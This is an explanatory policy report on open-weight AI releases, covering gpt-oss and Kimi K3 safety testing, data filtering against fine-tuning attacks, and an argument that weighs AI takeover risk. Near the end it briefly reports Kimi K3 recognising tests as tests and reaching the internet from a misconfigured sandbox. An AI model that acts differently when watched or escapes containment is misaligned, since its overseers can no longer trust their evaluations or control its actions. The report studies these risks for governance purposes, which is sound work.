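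Outside reviewers had some influence on the method. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang read an early draft, saw unpublished details and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. One result was the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, which gpt-oss could not have seen in training. But OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests and decided whether to publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary*, written shortly before the release, welcomed the company's promise to test the model first but fairly criticised the effort for being voluntary and having no external oversight.

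### What the tests could not settle

A worst-case test is limited by what its designers can achieve, and Wallace and colleagues listed several ways in which a determined attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had already improved results by dividing a task among several cooperating copies of a model. All of these can improve after a release, while the weights remain available. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore covers only the methods used in August 2025.

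Another gap is that an attacker might combine models, using a powerful hosted model for every step it will help with and an open model for the steps it refuses. The outside reviewers asked OpenAI to measure this, but OpenAI declined, saying that hosted models hardly ever refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. That is a good reason for not running the calculation, but it also means these questions cannot show how much an open model adds where a hosted model would refuse.

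The biology conclusion also depends partly on how safe o3 was, because falling short of a dangerous model would be less reassuring. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a perhaps 35% chance that o3 could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons if someone drew out its full abilities. He based this on o3 and similar models having outscored expert virologists on a written test. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides evidence against substantial help, but it was too small to settle the question.

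Developers may soon be unable to give the kind of assurance OpenAI gave. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement that it could not confidently rule out its newest public model helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A company considering whether to publish weights has to decide before such doubts are resolved.

### Inkling and a weaker test

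Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). The company held back a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, and released it on 30 July.

Its criteria appear in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company asks whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its safeguards, and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, by which it means that organisations can patch their systems and catch attacks. It then aims to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. For a more powerful model it describes a series of stages:

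1. Selected defenders use the model on the company's servers to find and repair weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it there to build protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
4. The public uses it under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect.
5. The company publishes the weights, if the earlier stages support doing so.

The company acknowledged that each stage gives defenders time but also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. It also has a commercial interest in the middle stages, because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. That interest does not make the stages a bad idea, and a fine-tuning service would give many customers most of what they want from open weights.

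Inkling skipped the public stages. Outside testers had early access, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, and the model was available on Tinker the same day. Thinking Machines considered this acceptable because Inkling was behind the most capable models. It had run its own tests, hired four outside organisations, and made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open models.

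This method resembles OpenAI's, which Thinking Machines credits, but the conclusion is weaker. OpenAI claimed that its model was below a fixed danger level, whereas Thinking Machines claimed mainly that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk existing open models already posed. Those models had improved a great deal in the eleven months since gpt-oss, so a purely relative test now allowed a more capable model. The company did say that failing to advance the frontier is not enough by itself. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

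Outsiders also have less to check. The company's post gives conclusions without scores, and Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. Thinking Machines has promised a fuller framework but has not yet said what evidence would move a model from one stage to the next, or what would keep it from advancing. Those are the rules that would bind the company when it has a more dangerous model to release.

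### Meta's divided releases

Meta has released some models openly and kept others closed, without a single rule that outsiders could use to predict whether it will publish the next model's weights. It built its reputation for openness on the Llama series, but *Beyond the Binary* points out that it published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August and Muse Spark Open in October, but kept Muse Wonder closed.

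The sequence looks like a tiered policy, with strong models published and the strongest withheld. It could equally be a commercial policy, because a company that wants to charge for its best model has a reason to withhold it even if it is safe. Publishing can also be commercially useful. *Beyond the Binary* mentions that giving away one kind of AI can raise demand for a developer's other products. Governments should therefore be careful about treating a company's choice as evidence of risk. Meta's decision to publish or withhold a model does not show whether the model is safe. Published thresholds and test results would make it possible to tell whether it is.

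### What tiered release would decide

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both concluded that their models were safe enough to publish, so neither company had to decide what to do with a model that wasn't. Two proposals address that case. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that public AI safety institutes develop the safety thresholds. Tse and colleagues wrote mainly for developers and sort models into green, yellow and red zones.

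| Position of the model | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold for concern | Publish the weights | Green: publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| At or past that threshold, with risks that restrictions can keep tolerable | If the scientific benefit is clear, let credentialed researchers download the model or use it in a sandbox (a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach) | Yellow: release in stages, offer hosted use, or limit access to vetted people |
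| Far enough above it that the risk is unacceptable | Possibly give most of the world no access | Red: suspend or postpone release and assess again |

A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards or trains it for harmful uses. OpenAI's results would probably have put gpt-oss in that zone.

The restricted options in the middle row differ more than the table shows. Researchers who download the weights can leak them through carelessness or dishonesty, while those who work in a sandbox never hold them. *Beyond the Binary* compares vetted downloads to the rules for using UK Biobank, a large collection of health data, where approved scientists must meet security standards. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a single leak of an AI model's weights may make all the access restrictions useless. For a model clearly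 past the threshold, the sandbox is the better choice, even though it limits some experiments.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights. They weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after expert modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three are worse after an open release, because every kind of attacker gets the model at once. An ability that would be tolerable in a hosted model can therefore be too dangerous to publish. OpenAI made part of this adjustment by testing strengthened versions of gpt-oss, but it measured them against the same High level it uses for hosted models.

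Tse and colleagues' fourth consideration implies that the same model might be too dangerous to publish in March but acceptable in September, if people have repaired the vulnerable software in between. This helps justify staged release, since a delay can reduce the harm even if the model does not change. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened hosted access, and published the weights once its safety evaluations and preparations were complete. But published weights become available in every country on the same day, including those that have repaired very little. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment with no numerical test, so a developer that is keen to publish could easily convince itself that the world is ready.

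### Greenblatt's argument about crossing the line

Most safety policies treat a dangerous biological capability as a reason to withhold the weights. Greenblatt questioned whether that is always right, even for people who worry about catastrophe. He considered open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Few people would die in most years, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions. He still thought the benefits would probably outweigh the deaths.

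Greenblatt's estimate starts from COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of much deadlier pandemics, and he did say that the worst possibilities account for much of the risk. He called the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent people would try. The estimate compares a world with such open models to a world without any, in which hosted models have good safeguards. It therefore measures the harm from having any such models, and a second, similar model would add less.

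At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths come to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights, such as cheaper software and more competition, were worth that much. He concluded that release would be harmful on balance if those were the only benefits.

He changed his answer because of a larger danger, that AI systems would eventually take control from humans. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from it and related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of about 8 billion people. Open weights might reduce the danger by letting outside researchers study capable models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. A year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

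That looks like a very low bar, which is why the argument is so sensitive to its assumptions. If the expected deaths are a hundred times lower, at 16 million, the required reduction is one part in 160, which is much harder to believe. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could increase the danger by helping more people build powerful AI. If they raised it by one part in 16,000, the expected toll from releasing them would double. He didn't try to fully justify the net benefit, and no existing measurement could detect an effect that small.

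One commenter on the post also doubted that safety researchers needed the largest models, writing that little safety research had used the full versions of DeepSeek's models because researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt replied that people did use fairly large models, but he accepted a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter. He had already conceded that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. The possibility of such access is the most important weakness in the case for release, because a sandbox or another form of vetted access could allow much of the research without giving the weights to terrorists.

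His recommendations were more cautious than the cost-benefit estimate suggests. He would not campaign for releasing such models, and thought a company that released one unilaterally would be acting aggressively. He also thought that people mainly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against release at this level, but should press companies to keep their existing promises. In his view, developers that do publish should at least test for the danger, leave virology data out of training and support stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level. His view of release would change once models could speed up AI research considerably or survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably once they could help design new biological weapons.

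A government has less reason than Greenblatt to accept the trade, because it is responsible for the people who would die. By his own reasoning, their deaths are worth accepting only if a small and unmeasured effect on a disputed future risk turns out to be beneficial. A government that shares his fears could pay for researchers to study such models in secure facilities, while his figures imply that any other government should want the weights withheld.

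## Academic models: OLMo, Evo 2 and why purpose does not settle safety

Much of the research that relies on open weights uses models with no obvious power to do serious harm. Universities and non-profit institutes publish such models so that other scientists can study them or build on them. Exempting "academic" releases from the rules for companies would mean judging a model by why it was built, which is a poor guide to what it can do. OLMo, a general language model, and Evo 2, a model of DNA, both come from non-profit institutes that published nearly everything about them. But Evo 2's developers left a large group of viruses out of its training data because they worried about what the model might be able to do with it.

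### What OLMo lets researchers do

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, develops OLMo (now spelled Olmo). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, uses it as the example of a completely open model. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical paper, lists the training data, code, training logs and checkpoints from every stage alongside the weights. Public money supports this kind of work. The US National Science Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA jointly awarded $152 million to a project Ai2 leads, according to Ai2 (2025).

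A hosted service gives researchers access only to the finished model, and usually only to its answers. To study how an ability developed, they also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a study comparing language models with the human brain, used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The first was saved after 1 billion tokens of training and the last after about 4 trillion, with each trained on roughly two and a half times as much text as the one before. These let the researchers look for the point in training when the model's internal activity began to predict activity on one side of the brain better than the other. They linked this difference to the model's growing command of the rules of language. The final weights alone would not have been enough, and the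 researchers knew of no better open-weight model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints.

A high test score means little if the model saw the questions during training, and outsiders can check for this only if the developer publishes the training data. Published data also lets researchers change one part of it, retrain the model and compare the results, which is the most direct way to learn what a particular kind of data contributes.

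Sharing the whole process also saves other laboratories from repeating experiments. Ai2 estimates from its internal research that exploratory work can, in some cases, account for 82% of the effort of training a model. In those cases, a developer that publishes only the final weights withholds most of what it learned. Other groups do build on Ai2's work. Ai2 reported in July 2026 that Danish Foundation Models is adapting FlexOlmo, an Ai2 design meant to combine expertise from several organisations without pooling their sensitive data.

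Olmo is not a frontier model. In December 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, including a 32-billion-parameter version that works through intermediate steps before answering. Ai2 called it the strongest fully open model of that kind, but it had little competition because few developers publish their data, and the claim predates the K2 Horizon models of September 2026. GeekWire reported that Ai2 also compared Olmo 3 with commercial open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. In *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, one of the developers claimed the best 32-billion-parameter base model (one without chat training) but conceded that the models "aren't huge". None of these comparisons puts Olmo near the best models of late 2026, but for research on how training works, that matters less than having the complete training record.

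Olmo's purpose has also shifted. GeekWire noted that Ai2 presented earlier versions mainly as scientific tools but is offering Olmo 3 for commercial use too. A regulator applying an exemption for academic models would have to decide whether Olmo 3 still qualifies, even though marketing a model to businesses does not make it more dangerous.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute, a biology research non-profit, built Evo 2 with NVIDIA and several universities. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learns to predict each letter from those before it, much as a language model predicts words. Mutations that the model gives a very low probability are more likely to damage a gene, so biologists can use it to judge which genetic variants may cause disease.

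The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The data came from bacteria, plants, animals and other living things, and from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues announced the model in February 2025 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* and released the weights, code and data under an open-source licence. By March 2026, when Nature published the work, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

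The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the project's leaders, told The New York Times (2026).

They tested the effect in three ways. One measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence:

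perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

N is the number of letters in the sequence, and each p is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. A model that gave all four letters equal probability would score 4, and one that always gave the correct letter a 50% probability would score 2. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes, meaning it predicted their sequences poorly. The researchers also compared its probabilities with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, and found no correlation. When they used the model to try to generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

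Arc's work with phages gives some idea of what the exclusion was meant to prevent. Researchers tested 285 phage designs, and 16 reproduced and slowed the growth of the target bacteria. Phages cannot infect people, and designs like these may one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the success rate of about 6% shows that such models can help design working viruses when trained on suitable data.

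All three tests examined the model as Arc released it. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion, and a later study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that additional training could restore some of the missing predictive ability. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that leaving out data slows or deters misuse without blocking it, and warns that general language models may help people remove such safeguards. The exclusion still helps somewhat, because it stops casual users and makes misuse harder for the rest. Anyone who got around it would have only a design, and Bengio and colleagues noted that AI-generated biological designs often fail in the laboratory.

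The exclusion also hinders some research. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a research model with about one billion parameters, trained on most catalogued viruses. Its developers hope such models will help scientists work out what newly discovered viruses do, which matters for public health. Evo 2 is of little use for this work on human viruses because its makers removed the knowledge it requires.

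### Data exclusion in language models

Fine-tuning can undo a trained refusal with little computing power because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. If developers excluded that knowledge from the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which requires more computing power and the right data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on language models. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in whether, and how strictly, the researchers filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data.

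The filter first checked documents against a list of keywords, and about 92% of those in the main training data passed without further checks. The strong version removed the rest. A weaker version treated the main data the same way, but in the final stage of training it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. This reduced the share of final-stage data removed from about 9% to about 5%. The two-step method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so its computing needs are not much of a reason to skip it.

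To measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

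They compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

| Test | Filtered models | Unfiltered models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | About chance when rating answers separately, somewhat better on multiple choice | Similar overall, with less knowledge showing on multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Protection unchanged | Protection quickly fails |
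| Fine-tuning on the filtered subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
| Supplying a document that contains the answer | Model can use it | Model struggles to use it |
| Fine-tuning and a document together | Protection fails | Protection fails |

The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, over ten times what earlier defences could resist but only about one part in 1,800 of the text the models were first trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that this resistance is modest in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a short fine-tuning job can probably run a longer one. They suggested that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the question set and its documents had cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet measured how much the need for such data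 would slow a real attacker.

The experiment has other limits. The models handled only text, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The questions tested knowledge rather than success in a laboratory. A determined attacker might also find better methods than the researchers tried. The researchers hoped that teaching a model false biology would add protection, but it did no better than filtering alone.

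Filtering training data probably works better against biological dangers than against some others. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that filtering has not reliably stopped models from producing abusive text, and suggested that it works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking skills would be hard to filter out by that standard, because many of them are ordinary programming skills.

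Data exclusion has not always worked on larger models, even for biology. The attempt on gpt-oss failed, and later work on Evo 2 found other weaknesses. A developer can reasonably count data exclusion as one layer of protection, but still has to test what someone could do with the model after altering it, as OpenAI did.

### How common safeguards are

Few developers of biological AI tools take precautions like Arc's. Bengio and colleagues cited a survey in which only 3% of 375 such tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. A separate study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About 14% of the highest-performing tools were therefore both fully open source and rated as having high potential for misuse.

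The 3% figure covers many tools that may not need safeguards, since a model that predicts the stability of an industrial enzyme, for example, poses little risk. The second study counted accessibility as part of the potential for misuse, which partly explains why so many of the tools it rated risky were open. The figures also come from different samples, so they can't be combined to calculate how many high-risk tools lack safeguards.

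They do show that an academic exemption would be a poor fit for biology, where Bengio and colleagues found that most AI tools have open weights. Some developers restrict access, as Google DeepMind does by limiting its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Bengio and colleagues also noted that general AI systems can now operate specialised biological tools through ordinary conversation. A tool that only specialists could use at release may therefore become easier for others to use later, without any change to its weights.

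Researchers have had little official help deciding what to do. Dr. Hanke, a scientist interviewed by The New York Times, called the Evo team's precaution commendable because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere". The US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy on high-risk life science research shortly before that interview, in the summer of 2026.

### Controlling access to hazardous data

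Leaving data out of a model offers less protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it. Some researchers therefore want to control the data as well. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported in February that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework that would treat certain infectious-disease data like sensitive health records. Scientists could still use the data if they first met certain conditions. As with model weights, the argument for acting early is that nobody can recall data once it is on the open web.

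*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary that uses Evo 2 as an example, proposes evaluating models during an embargo before release. Evaluators would have to consider what a model could do after someone trained it on additional biological data, much as OpenAI tested strengthened versions of gpt-oss. The embargo would also give people outside the developer time to prepare.

Controls on data would burden scientists. Somebody would have to decide which data are hazardous, check applicants and run secure computers, and a small laboratory may drop a project rather than wait for approval. Restrictions also make results harder to reproduce. According to the commentary, outsiders also cannot easily judge the abilities of a model trained on data they cannot see. Even O'Brien and colleagues, who published their models and filtering code, withheld the documents they had filtered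 out.

The best reply is that controls could be narrow. Arc's training data has been downloaded more than 48,000 times, and requiring approval each time would have been a large burden with little benefit, because Arc had already removed the viruses of most concern. A rule covering only the few datasets that would most help someone design a dangerous virus would leave nearly all biological data open. Independent teams could still check work on restricted data by reproducing it inside a secure facility, though this would be slower than downloading a file. Some controlled access already exists, since researchers must register to obtain the documents behind O'Brien and colleagues' test questions.

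Such a scheme could do little about dangerous data that are already public. It would be most useful for new experimental results, particularly detailed measurements of what makes a virus more harmful. A model might learn more from these than from another collection of genomes. Research funders could require that such results be protected before publication, and pay for the secure computing through the grant. That would leave individual laboratories with less of the cost and would not require a new law.

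### Three models compared

The same four questions apply to Olmo, Evo 2 and a hypothetical frontier general model that can carry out serious cyberattacks or give substantial help with biological weapons.

| Question | Olmo 3.1 32B | Evo 2 40B | Frontier general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | General reasoning, writing and coding, well below the frontier | Predicts and designs DNA, but performs poorly on human viruses | A wide range of expert tasks, including dangerous ones |
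| What risk would publication add? | Very little, since stronger open models are available | Limited as released, but uncertain after further training | Potentially very large |
| What is the research value of the weights? | High, together with the data and checkpoints | High for adapting the model and studying how it works | High for safety research, though smaller models can answer some questions |
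| Would structured access serve? | Poorly for research on training, and the risk gives little reason to require it | Well for scoring genetic variants, less well for adapting the model | Well for many uses, and in a sandbox for close study |

OLMo is the easiest of these models to justify releasing openly. Keeping it on Ai2's servers would do little to protect the public and would prevent scientists from examining and repeating its training. People could still misuse it in ordinary ways, such as writing spam, but they can already use stronger open models for that.

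Evo 2 is a closer case, and its users need different levels of access. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of a gene linked to a hereditary bleeding disorder, scored 565 variants with NVIDIA's hosted version of Evo 2. The researcher needed only the scores, so a hosted service was enough. Another team turned Evo 2 into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500, according to Arc. Others have examined the model's internal features to see what it learned about genes. Projects like these need much deeper access than a service that returns a score. Publishing the weights was defensible because Arc's tests found little ability with human viruses, but the later findings on durability make that decision harder to defend than it seemed in 2025.

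The decision would be different if Arc had included the viruses in the training data and the model had become good at designing dangerous ones, even with the same institute, scientific purpose and number of parameters. Arc could still have offered hosted access for scoring harmless variants and let vetted virologists use the full model in a secure facility. Publishing the weights would have made the ability to design dangerous viruses available to people who wanted to use it for harm.

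Restricted access can also recover some of what data exclusion removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only. The model's ability to use knowledge someone supplies, which they found to be a weakness in filtered open models, would then be useful. Scientists with a good reason could get help with sensitive biology, while other users would get a model that lacked the knowledge.

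Frontier models are the hardest to justify publishing, and an academic origin would not change that. If a company gave its model to a university laboratory that then put the weights online for research, criminals would get the same weights as if the company had released them itself. Academic affiliation is also hard to define. Researchers from universities and the Arc Institute worked on Evo 2 with researchers from NVIDIA and smaller AI companies.

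A model's size is no better guide to its safety than its purpose. The formula for training compute introduced earlier gives about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations for Evo 2 40B, which matches the estimate by Brixi and colleagues. That is about 22 times the 10²³ threshold that the 2023 executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A one-billion-parameter model such as LucaVirus would reach the threshold only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, far more than Evo 2 used. The threshold would therefore cover Evo 2, whose developers left out human viruses, but probably miss LucaVirus, a much smaller model trained on them. This does not show that LucaVirus is dangerous. Finding out would require testing what it can do, and its small size does not justify skipping that test.

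The most practical argument for an academic exemption is that universities cannot afford the kind of testing OpenAI carried out. The concern is fair, but exempting models by capability would spare most universities that expense just as well. A regulator could approve a general model after a few inexpensive public tests if it scored well below models already in wide use and had no specialised training on hazardous data. Biological models trained on data about dangerous pathogens would need closer examination even when they are small. If a university built a model that needed the full set of tests, the government could pay for them, which would be better than finding out after release that the model should not have been released.

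## Kimi K3 and the 2026 argument over banning Chinese open models

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tests, and promised to publish its weights. Within ten days US officials were discussing limits on Chinese models, and most of the largest American technology companies had signed a letter against restricting open weights. By early December the government had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent the chips they train on, but had not barred American companies from using Chinese models.

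### From restricted American models to an open letter

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to top closed models. This raised interest in open ones, since nobody can withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded. The same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer expected to keep offensive cyber abilities away from malicious users. He agreed, because open-weight models were catching up.

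Moonshot released K3 on 16 July as a hosted service and said the weights would follow by 27 July. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that officials were soon considering procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The year before, the Commerce Department had looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. On 23 July a White House official alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build K3. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

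On 24 July, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought the signatories' worry about limits imposed in the name of safety was reasonable, given what had happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

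Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply on 27 July. Moonshot released K3's weights the same day, according to Anzen Research, a small independent auditor. After that the government could no longer stop anyone from getting the model, though it could still influence which American companies used it.

### What tests of K3 found

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot stored each weight in about four bits, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Running it requires expensive server hardware, which most hobbyists don't have but a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent.

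Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai (Zhipu) had released a month earlier, scored 91.2%. Strong models score nearly the same on this test, so K3's closeness to the American leaders is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

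The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested K3's cyber abilities before the weights came out. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model works through stages, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the last stage. The most capable American models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

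The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed noted that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further from finishing than its step count alone would indicate. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

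One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about K3's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at seven attempts and 90% at 22. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore be much more likely to succeed than the rate for a single attempt suggests. However, real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a deliberate path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

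K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. K3's lower scores therefore show what any user could get from it, while the American scores show abilities that the companies try to withhold from the public.

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and neither of their tests covered biology. K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested a copy of K3 outside Moonshot's service and found it strong on self-contained technical tasks and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised a test as a test, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour changed several-fold between two configurations.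 Some of the refusals Anzen recorded came from a hosting provider's filters, not the model. A single safety score for K3 is therefore hard to interpret. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes K3 reaching the internet from a misconfigured test environment, with no reported harm.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding a closed model that performed about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July 2026 to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese models. CAISI made its own comparisons in an evaluation of DeepSeek's model (CAISI, 2026) and in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI,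 a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates for general ability and, in *Open-weight models*, for cyber ability.

| Estimate | Open model | Abilities compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
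| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The choice of test makes a large difference. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, but on long attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI gave the long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or a general weakness at long tasks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried to get their best performance.

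UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its measurements. Epoch's October estimate is not evidence that the gap has widened again, because Epoch uses different tests. UK AISI also warned against projecting its result forward. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability UK AISI had seen, and nobody knew how soon open models would match them.

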